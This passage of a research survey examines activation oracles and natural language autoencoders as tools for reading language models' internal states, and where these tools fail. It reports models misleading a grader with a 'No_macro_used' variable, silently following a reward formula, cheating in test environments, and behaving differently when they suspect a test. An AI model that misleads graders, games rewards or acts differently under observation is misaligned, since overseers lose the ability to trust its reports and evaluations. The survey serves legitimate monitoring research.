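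Their most informative test held the text constant. They wrote pairs of problems in which one version left out a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then took neutral phrases from the model's reasoning about the complete version, such as "No, because it's a", and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete one. The oracle received activations from the same tokens in both cases, but the model lacked a necessary fact in only one. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information in 59 percent of cases where nothing was missing, and it never identified the missing fact in the incomplete problems.

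Jakkli and colleagues found the same reliance on nearby words in a further test. They changed a model's earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but left the tokens at the point of measurement unchanged. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each of those answers repeated a word from just before that point. Training oracles to predict nearby text may encourage this reliance.

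The oracle's own knowledge also confounded the results. Chinese models often deny or withhold facts about politically sensitive events, and an oracle might reveal those facts. But an oracle built from such a model has learned the same facts. In a very small test, the oracle detected censorship about Tiananmen in three of three tries without activations and in two of three with them. Oracle training seems to have weakened the model's tendency to avoid the subject. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the study, recommends that every evaluation control for text inversion and include a run without activations.

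The oracles also did some things well in the same study. When the researchers pushed a model very slightly toward talking like a pirate, its reply looked normal to another model, but the oracle mentioned the mysteries of the sea.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses through training in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). They suspected that many LatentQA questions can't be answered from the activations, which would teach an oracle to guess. To replace these questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on text the actor itself had written, supplied activations from five neighboring layers, and doubled the strength of the insertion.

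Bauer and colleagues measured the results on AObench, a new set of tests that includes secret words, missing information, and identical tokens in different contexts. The average score, where zero is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, with the largest single gain coming from the new questions. A combined score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent as they added the changes. They still call the gain in capability marginal and say that the new oracles hallucinate frequently.

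Some of the earlier failures came from how researchers used the oracles. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 if it received only the last activation and 2.10 if it received the last 50. The higher score beat the text-only control, which was the score of the same base model reading the full text. Oracles built on Qwen models also tend to answer "no" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for *sycophancy*, where a model gives the answer its user wants, the original oracle's answers were right only half the time, but its probability of "yes" was higher for a random sycophantic case than for a random honest one 83 percent of the time. Jakkli and colleagues had found at most 60 percent on their version of the task, so the result depends a good deal on the setup.

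The text-only control is less informative when the explainer is a copy of the actor. The copy can compute the same activations from the same text, so it may match an oracle that reads them directly. Bauer and colleagues trained such a text-only model early in their project and saw similar performance, but they were too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would add little to the monitoring of an unmodified model. It could still show which activation contains a piece of information, or how a fine-tuned actor differs from the original.

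### Leading questions

An oracle's answer depends on the question as well as the activation, and the question suggests what kind of answer would fit. For example, "Is the model missing any information?" suggests an answer that names a missing fact, and a language model can always produce one. If the activation doesn't contain the answer, the oracle hasn't been trained to decline, so it takes the topic from the question and fills in the details from its general knowledge.

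In the ice cube example, the oracle was asked what information was missing and named the number of fish caught on the first day. When asked what the model was uncertain about, it named the number of fish in the pond, and when asked about alternatives, it brought up the hens. The activation may have conveyed that this was a word problem about counting, with the oracle filling in the rest to suit each question. An overseer who read only the first answer might conclude that the model had noticed a gap in the problem.

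A question that contains a possible answer is riskier still. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the actor was given text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. The LatentQA verbalizer answered that the official currency was "indeed the Shekel" when its prompt insisted on the shekel, but corrected the prompt to the New Zealand dollar when the forint was only tentatively suggested. Even harmless rewording lowered LatentQA's accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. Torrielli and colleagues saw a simpler version of the problem with secret words, where the oracle often gave the wrong answer "secret", a word taken from the question.

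Researchers can remove some of this influence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeated the question with the options reversed and averaged the difference between the oracle's scores for the two words. This offsets a preference for whichever option comes last. But both versions of the question assume that the model has a belief about the matter, and averaging can't correct for that. An auditor could check the effect of this assumption by asking the same question about activations from unrelated text. If the oracle gives much the same answer, the question probably produced it.

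### Concepts an oracle has learned to ignore

Oracles can also fail to report information that is plainly present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle read a particular actor worse after training on that actor's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy. The results below are for actors that gave hints about their word and were trained only on this game, which probably made the word easier to read than in Karvonen and colleagues' actors.

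| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| An actor hiding a different word | 71% |
| An actor hiding the same word | 35% |

The gap was much smaller for actors that had learned to refuse questions about their word, and every oracle had difficulty reading those actors. In another test, one actor hid both "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on a "leaf" actor tended to miss "leaf" and report "moon", and the "moon" oracles did the reverse.

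The information had still reached the oracle. A linear classifier could identify the hidden word from the oracle's activations with accuracy well above chance, even though the oracle didn't output it. Removing the effect of oracle training from a group of middle layers brought the probability of the right word back up. When such an oracle's output omits a concept, overseers can't conclude that the actor's activations lack it.

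Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot with other behaviors. An oracle trained on a model with a fondness for Italian food was poor at detecting that fondness in related models but could detect a fixation on submarines. An oracle trained on the submarine model had the opposite weakness. They suggest that if the training activations always contain a trace of Italian food and no training answer depends on it, the oracle learns to ignore it.

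Auditors may not have a model without the bad habit to train an oracle on. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles trained on the original model and then examined fine-tuned versions, so any new habit stood out. If a bad habit arises during a model's earliest training, there may be no earlier version without it, and the oracle would learn to ignore the habit the auditor is looking for. Both studies used small models and behaviors fully present from the start of oracle training, so they don't establish how strongly an oracle would learn to ignore a habit that develops gradually.

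### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

If oracles are often wrong, auditors need to know which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared several measures of confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples per method and oracle. In one, they asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In another, they asked the same question 20 times with some randomness and counted how often the most common answer came up. In a third, *forced choice*, they compared the probabilities the oracle assigned to the 20 possible words instead of letting it write freely.

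The last three columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5.

| Oracle | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | Stated confidence | Agreement of 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
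| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence did not indicate whether their answers were correct. Gemma-2-9B gave 100 almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was more confident on average when it was wrong. Forced choice was the best method on every oracle. It also found many words that the free answers missed, so the oracles had extracted more from the activations than their free answers showed. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words, and often gave a generic word such as "password" instead.

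Forced choice needs a list of possible answers, though, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem doesn't have. The auditor can instead check whether the oracle's repeated answers agree. In Bauer and colleagues' test on secret words, 46.6 percent of the oracle's answers were right. When they kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but this meant discarding four cases in five.

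Agreement helps with errors that vary from one try to the next. It is unlikely to catch a verbalizer that infers "Pakistan" from a name, since the verbalizer would probably make the same inference every time. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle kept predicting "10" and "12" for arithmetic problems with answers as different as 138 and −8369. An auditor who relied on agreement alone might accept those predictions. Running the oracle on a different problem, or with no activations, would expose them.

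## How are explainers trained without labeled answers, and what have they found?

Researchers train activation oracles on questions whose answers they already know, such as what tone a chatbot was told to use. Nobody has such answers for most of what an activation contains. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, doesn't need them. A second model, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description. The description gets a high score if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The verbalizer also receives no question about the activation, so it can't take its topic from one, as the oracles did with the missing fish.

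### From activation to English and back

Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few learned directions, an NLA rebuilds it from English text. The method uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The actor reads a passage. Its weights stay frozen throughout. The researchers record its activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rescale h to length 1.
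2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the actor, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token. It writes four or five snippets of text that describe h.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the actor cut off after the layer that h came from, reads only those snippets. A learned linear adjustment turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at h, written ĥ.

Training tries to minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the guess. To make this error easier to interpret, the researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*:

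FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the guesses miss by an average of 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a description of under 500 tokens carried more than half of the variation and lost the rest.

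### Keeping the text readable

This objective rewards any text that the reconstructor can decode, even if a person can't understand it. In early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled while FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the actor's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe each passage up to the cut. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

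The prompt asked Opus which four or five features a language model would be using at that point in the text to predict the next words. One passage on Korean history broke off partway through the name "Joseon", and Opus wrote that the name had to be completed before anything else could follow. Opus saw only the text, not the activations, so although the method doesn't need correct answers, the verbalizer was first trained on guesses about which features another model would be using. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer kept the style of Opus's descriptions through all its later training, and it may have kept some of their assumptions too.

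The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no descriptions from Opus. The verbalizer writes several candidate descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from each one. The closer the prediction is to the true activation, the higher the verbalizer's reward. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression, with the true activations as targets.

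A penalty holds the verbalizer near its original way of writing. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with the ones it had after the warm start. This is a *Kullback–Leibler* penalty, which in its usual form is

sum over tokens of p × log(p/q),

where p is a token's probability now and q its probability after the warm start. If the two sets of probabilities match, the penalty is zero. If the verbalizer has come to give a probability of 0.5 to a token that used to get 0.001, that token alone adds 0.5 × ln(500), or about 3.1. Drifting into a private code is therefore expensive. The penalty doesn't preserve good writing, however, and the quality of the text declined steadily over training.

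FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Applying it to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

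Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at around the same time. It also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, gives them a supervised warm start, and trains with reinforcement learning under a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit this work. Their version differs in some details, and they applied it to Anthropic's largest models and tested it as an auditing tool.

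They also tested whether descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. On five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain, NLAs for three Claude models improved over training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83 to 86 percent on a classification task for Opus 4.6). The researchers note that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five. The results therefore compare early and late versions of an NLA but don't meet Li and colleagues' standard of beating an explainer that has only the text.

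### A planned rhyme

A good reconstruction doesn't establish that the English is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for outside evidence for their NLA findings. They began with a case that other researchers had already studied. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Haiku 3.5 had represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. Similarly, at the line break, the description from an NLA for the newer Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of the verse. It also contained invented lines, including one about painting in a white jacket.

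To test the claim about the rhyme, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two results. They then *steered* the actor, which means that they added a vector to its activation while it was running. At the line break, h became

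h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. At strengths of 0.5 and above, where the added vector is at least half as long as the activation itself, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings. The most common replacements were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses fell apart, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

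Replacing the activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Perhaps the Opus NLA was trained at a layer where the plan matters less, or the plan is spread over several tokens.

The edited text contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the push could have made those words more likely even if the model had not planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. It followed up an incident in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script despite instructions not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to true. The model's written output gave no reason for the variable, but the NLA described it as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

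The researchers studied this kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a toy problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula and almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, then used the difference between the original and edited versions to steer the model at a single token of the formula. This made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than steering in a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as an answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting the right word.

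This is better evidence than the rhyme, with some limits. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also offer a more modest reading. Since the added vector carries the content of the edit, the model may respond as if its prompt had stated that even numbers are penalized. The state would then affect the choice, but it might represent the instructions rather than a belief about the reward. The toy problem also used a different model and task, so it doesn't confirm what the NLA wrote about Mythos Preview's motive.

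### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, so the mention of vodka probably didn't cause the switch. According to the descriptions, the model had fixated on the idea that the user was a Russian speaker writing in a second language.

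A verbalizer that often mentions foreign languages would produce such descriptions by chance. To check for this, the researchers counted mentions of languages in five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The verbalizer mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began to use it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

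The descriptions suggested where to look for the cause. If some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, a model trained on them would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues and answer in it. The researchers later found training data of this kind. An explainer that reads only transcripts could have attributed the switches to the mention of vodka, and the obvious fix would have been to train the model to ignore such words. Finding the data makes the translated prompts a much more credible explanation, although only retraining without those examples would establish that they caused the switches.

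No one had to think of the right question to get this result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question to an oracle would have led them to it.

### An ignored tool result

In its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes disregarded surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The system prompt said that the user couldn't see tool outputs, but it also told the model to report results accurately.

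The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 itself before calling the tool, and then went back to that answer. They mentioned deception and something being incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus registered the discrepancy with the tool's result as it answered, and hadn't planned to deceive, though someone reading only the transcript might conclude that it lied about what the tool had returned.

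They checked the account with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote the final answer, it drew on both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. This supports the claim about where 491 came from, but it gives much less support to the claim about intent, because a model that meant to hide the tool's result could also have calculated 491 in advance. The claim about intent depends on where the references to deception appeared.

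### Does the model know it is being tested?

Safety tests put a model in staged situations, so the results are informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

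The researchers could not check directly what the model believed, so they changed conditions that ought to make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grader model then checked each description for awareness of being tested, and one positive description was enough to flag the transcript. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions. But even if only one description in a thousand were wrongly positive, about 5 percent of transcripts would be flagged by mistake, assuming independent errors (1 − 0.999^50).

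The researchers compared 16 evaluations (seven of alignment, nine of capability) with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts from inside Anthropic, or 4 percent. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports a rate of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16 percent on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1 percent on ordinary conversations from its chat service. Two flags in 50 could reflect a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so the evidence for a difference from real coding use comes mostly from the evaluations with rates well above 5 percent.

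In the blackmail test, by contrast, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model voiced its suspicion. This was the only evaluation where the model often did so. One reason for the gap is that the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a long response. But even at tokens right next to the voiced suspicion, the descriptions didn't mention it. So when the descriptions don't mention suspicion, an auditor can't take that as good evidence that the model had none.

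The researchers also steered the model toward or away from test awareness. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and those on a matched prompt that didn't, then added or subtracted that difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they sampled, the NLA measure rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it. This held even for question sets where the model never mentioned being tested.

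Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For instance, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from a chemist asking which of four compounds they had just made in the lab. The NLA measure was lower or unchanged on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

### A belief, or a reaction to artificial prompts?

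In October 2026 Šekrst and Geld objected that none of these manipulations tests the central claim in the verbalizer's output, that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that encoded how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would rise and fall in the same way. They accept that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use.

Some details of the experiments suggest that the method may detect content that resembles a test even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, but a model could recognize the style of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in a question from a student revising for an exam. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method seems to have picked up the topic of testing.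 Rewriting a prompt to be more realistic changes both its format and any reason for suspicion, so this manipulation can't separate the two.

The objection also applies to steering, even though the prompt stays the same. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer would receive the concept of testing directly, regardless of what the model believed about its situation. The result is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to that concept when it is present, but weaker evidence about what the model believes.

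One control counts somewhat against the objection. Besides ordinary conversations, the researchers included real ones that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around its safeguards. These can look a lot like safety tests, yet the NLA measure stayed low. So superficial resemblance to a safety test is not enough to produce the high rates, although a more specific feature, such as a benchmark's format, could still be enough.

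A direct test would use cases where a prompt's appearance and the model's belief about being tested should not match. For example, real users could send exam-style questions, and researchers could give the model natural-looking prompts after telling it credibly that they were part of a test. Šekrst and Geld suggest checking a claim about what a state does by editing the claim, steering with the resulting difference, and seeing whether the model's behavior changes as the claim predicts. The distinction between appearance and belief may not matter for some purposes. If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, tests with artificial prompts will make it look safer than it is, whether or not it believes it is being tested. The distinction does matter when choosing a remedy, because more realistic prompts address a reaction to format, but a model that believes it is being tested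 could have formed that belief from other clues.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions. They don't treat it as a probability. A rate of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model was 20 percent confident, or that it suspected a test one time in five.

### Test awareness in newer audits

Anthropic has used NLAs in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the researchers planned to add checks for unspoken test awareness to later audits. Anthropic has continued to report on the issue in its system cards, which it publishes with new models. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always express. For Claude Sonnet 5, it wrote that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behavior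 so far.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also reports scores for whether test awareness shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The interpretability tools might not have included NLAs, so the figures aren't evidence for NLAs in particular.

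A score of 6 is also a causal claim, which internal readings alone can't establish. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes the model's behavior. A simple experiment on a sibling model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did so in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and a model told it is being tested may not act like one that only suspects it.

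## Does rebuilding an activation from its description show the description is true?

In its announcement of NLAs, Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can directly check what an activation encodes. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score doesn't measure whether the explanation is true, because words can be enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does.

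### Identifying a state and describing it

In Šekrst and Geld's example of the state that fires on "sorry" and "unfortunately", they call the claim about the words an identifying clause and the claim about softening bad news a characterizing clause. The two quoted words may be enough to locate the activation, in which case the reconstructor would rebuild it just as well without the characterizing clause. If the verbalizer had instead written that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words shifted the rebuilt activation. They compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick a suspect out of a lineup but doesn't establish what the suspect did that night.

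A description can also be true without explaining anything. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so they would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only Texas. But only the first phrase explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

One objection is that characterizing words clearly do affect the reconstruction, as when the edit from "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that such words affect the score only through where they move the vector, and that the claim was tested by steering the model, not by the score. The reply seems right, but the score could still be useful. If false clauses usually moved the rebuilt activation away from the real one, most of them would still lower the score, but how often that happens is an empirical question.

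Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a good reconstruction score doesn't by itself show that a description is true. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading them. The reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, but a person reading the descriptions would get every claim about honesty or deception backwards. The proof covers any consistent relabeling of this kind. It doesn't show that training produces one, and the warm start and the penalty for changing style make a wholesale swap unlikely.

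Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for milder private codes by paraphrasing their NLAs' descriptions, shuffling the bullet points, and translating the text into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Themes, details and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked how often the descriptions made true claims about the input. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on passages of ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims that could be checked against the text. About 64 percent of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of those that named an entity and 24 percent of those that gave a detail such as a quotation. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but also mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok",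 a real chronicle that the passage didn't name. Most false claims were related to the text in this way.

The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences appeared on average but were noisy within single passages, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one claim. The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true.

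Šekrst and Geld read the deletion results as evidence for their view. They argue that a measure of truth would penalize all false claims equally, whereas this score penalizes false claims less when they are close to the text. This criticism is a little unfair. The mention of the Joseon chronicle is false as a claim about what the passage names, but it does convey that the passage is about Joseon history, and the reconstructor can use that. The results fit a score that gives credit for partly true content and subtracts little for the false part.

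Their other point is harder to answer. If the score favors true claims, more training should make descriptions more accurate, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any characterizing clause.

### Starting an NLA on false descriptions

Denamganaï also cites an experiment from July 2026 that tested how much the reward favors true descriptions. Two researchers used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They varied only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start, so any difference between the finished NLAs should come from those descriptions.

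In the first version, they added one sentence to the end of every description: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the full run. In the second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. This took slightly longer to remove, with mentions of Carthage remaining in 9 percent of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for it.

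The researchers attribute this to the verbalizer's limit of 150 tokens per description. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, so it wastes tokens.

In the third version, they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. They trained one NLA on these false descriptions and a control on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit to claims that were partly right.

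| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although 99.3 percent of one's claims were false and the other was right about ten times as often. The 0.02 difference in their scores was too small to identify the worse NLA with any confidence. Reinforcement learning made the false-start NLA slightly more accurate, so the reward may weakly favor true claims, but it made the control less accurate by a much larger amount.

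Together with the third version, the Carthage results suggest that training removes words that don't vary with the activation but can leave false claims that do. This matters for Anthropic's own NLAs, which also started from Claude's guesses. If Claude tended to attribute suspicion to models whenever a passage resembled a test, those claims would vary with the input, and reinforcement learning might well preserve them.

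The last few words of a description may partly explain how it can work when nearly all of it is false. Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when it was supposed to get everything wrong. In one case the passage broke off at "exer", partway through the word "exercise". The false-start NLA wrongly described the passage as being about a book but correctly reported the fragment "exer". The activation came from that last token, so knowing it probably helps the reconstructor a great deal.

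*Some observations about NLA explanations* supports this with a test on Gemma 3 12B. The NLA's descriptions usually have three paragraphs, and the last describes the final token. Removing that paragraph hurt the reconstruction far more than removing the other two together. The researchers who ran the false-start experiment also trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, and it reached 0.67. However, *NLA thought anchors* reports that the first sentence mattered most in its setup.

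The false claims may also carry information. If Claude's inventions differ consistently between a passage about textiles and one about exercise, a reconstructor can learn the pattern even if none of the inventions are true.

A quick follow-up suggests that many styles of description work about equally well. The verbalizer at first tried to quote the last 64 tokens of the text, which it did badly. After reinforcement learning it reached 0.67, the same as a newly trained control, and its descriptions were by then loose imitations of the passages. Given a text in which one web company warned a television network that another web company was cheating the network, the NLA produced a paragraph about the difficulty of finding a good web developer.

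These experiments used one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Even the control was much less accurate than the Opus 4.6 NLA. A larger model trained on more data might not learn to reconstruct so well from false descriptions. The result still refutes the general claim that a high score requires true descriptions.

### Claims the reconstruction doesn't need

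Deleting a claim shortens the description as well as removing its content. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, instead changed each claim to a false alternative and left the rest alone. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto scored each reconstruction as

(cosine similarity to the real activation − chance level) / (1 − chance level),

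so a useless reconstruction scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The descriptions averaged 0.84. A claim counted as *grounded* if changing it lowered the score by more than a set amount. With that amount at 0.05, about 2 percent of the claims were grounded. Stricter and looser settings gave 1.6 and 4.2 percent.

These figures are lower bounds, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share of grounded claims would be 7 or 8 percent, which is still very low. A claim also counts as grounded whenever the reconstructor used it, even if the claim is false.

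Dingeto then altered whole descriptions to find out what the reconstructor did use.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the content words | 0.04 |

Rewording the descriptions had little effect on the reconstruction score, but removing their content words lowered it sharply. So the reconstructor relies on a description's gist and makes little use of its specific facts. The activation may not contain many of those facts. Linear classifiers trained on the activations recovered specific facts with about 6 percent accuracy after correction for chance, compared with 18 percent for the gist. A verbalizer that learned in its warm start to give names and quotations must invent them when the activation contains none.

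A different problem appeared in small models that Dingeto trained from scratch on made-up stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description placed her at a market with a mirror and said she went on to paint, although the activation came from before the story revealed what she did next. The description scored 0.94. The reconstructor was relying on the three false words, since changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing "Mia", the one correct detail, lowered it by only 0.01.

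Dingeto calls such words private codes, and they developed in all five ordinary training runs. A second, separately trained reconstructor mostly didn't depend on them, so their meaning was private to the original pair. The published Qwen NLA does not seem to rely on private codes, since its score survived paraphrasing. Denamganaï also found that an outside reconstructor did as well as the original with the Qwen descriptions, although the original had some advantage for Gemma.

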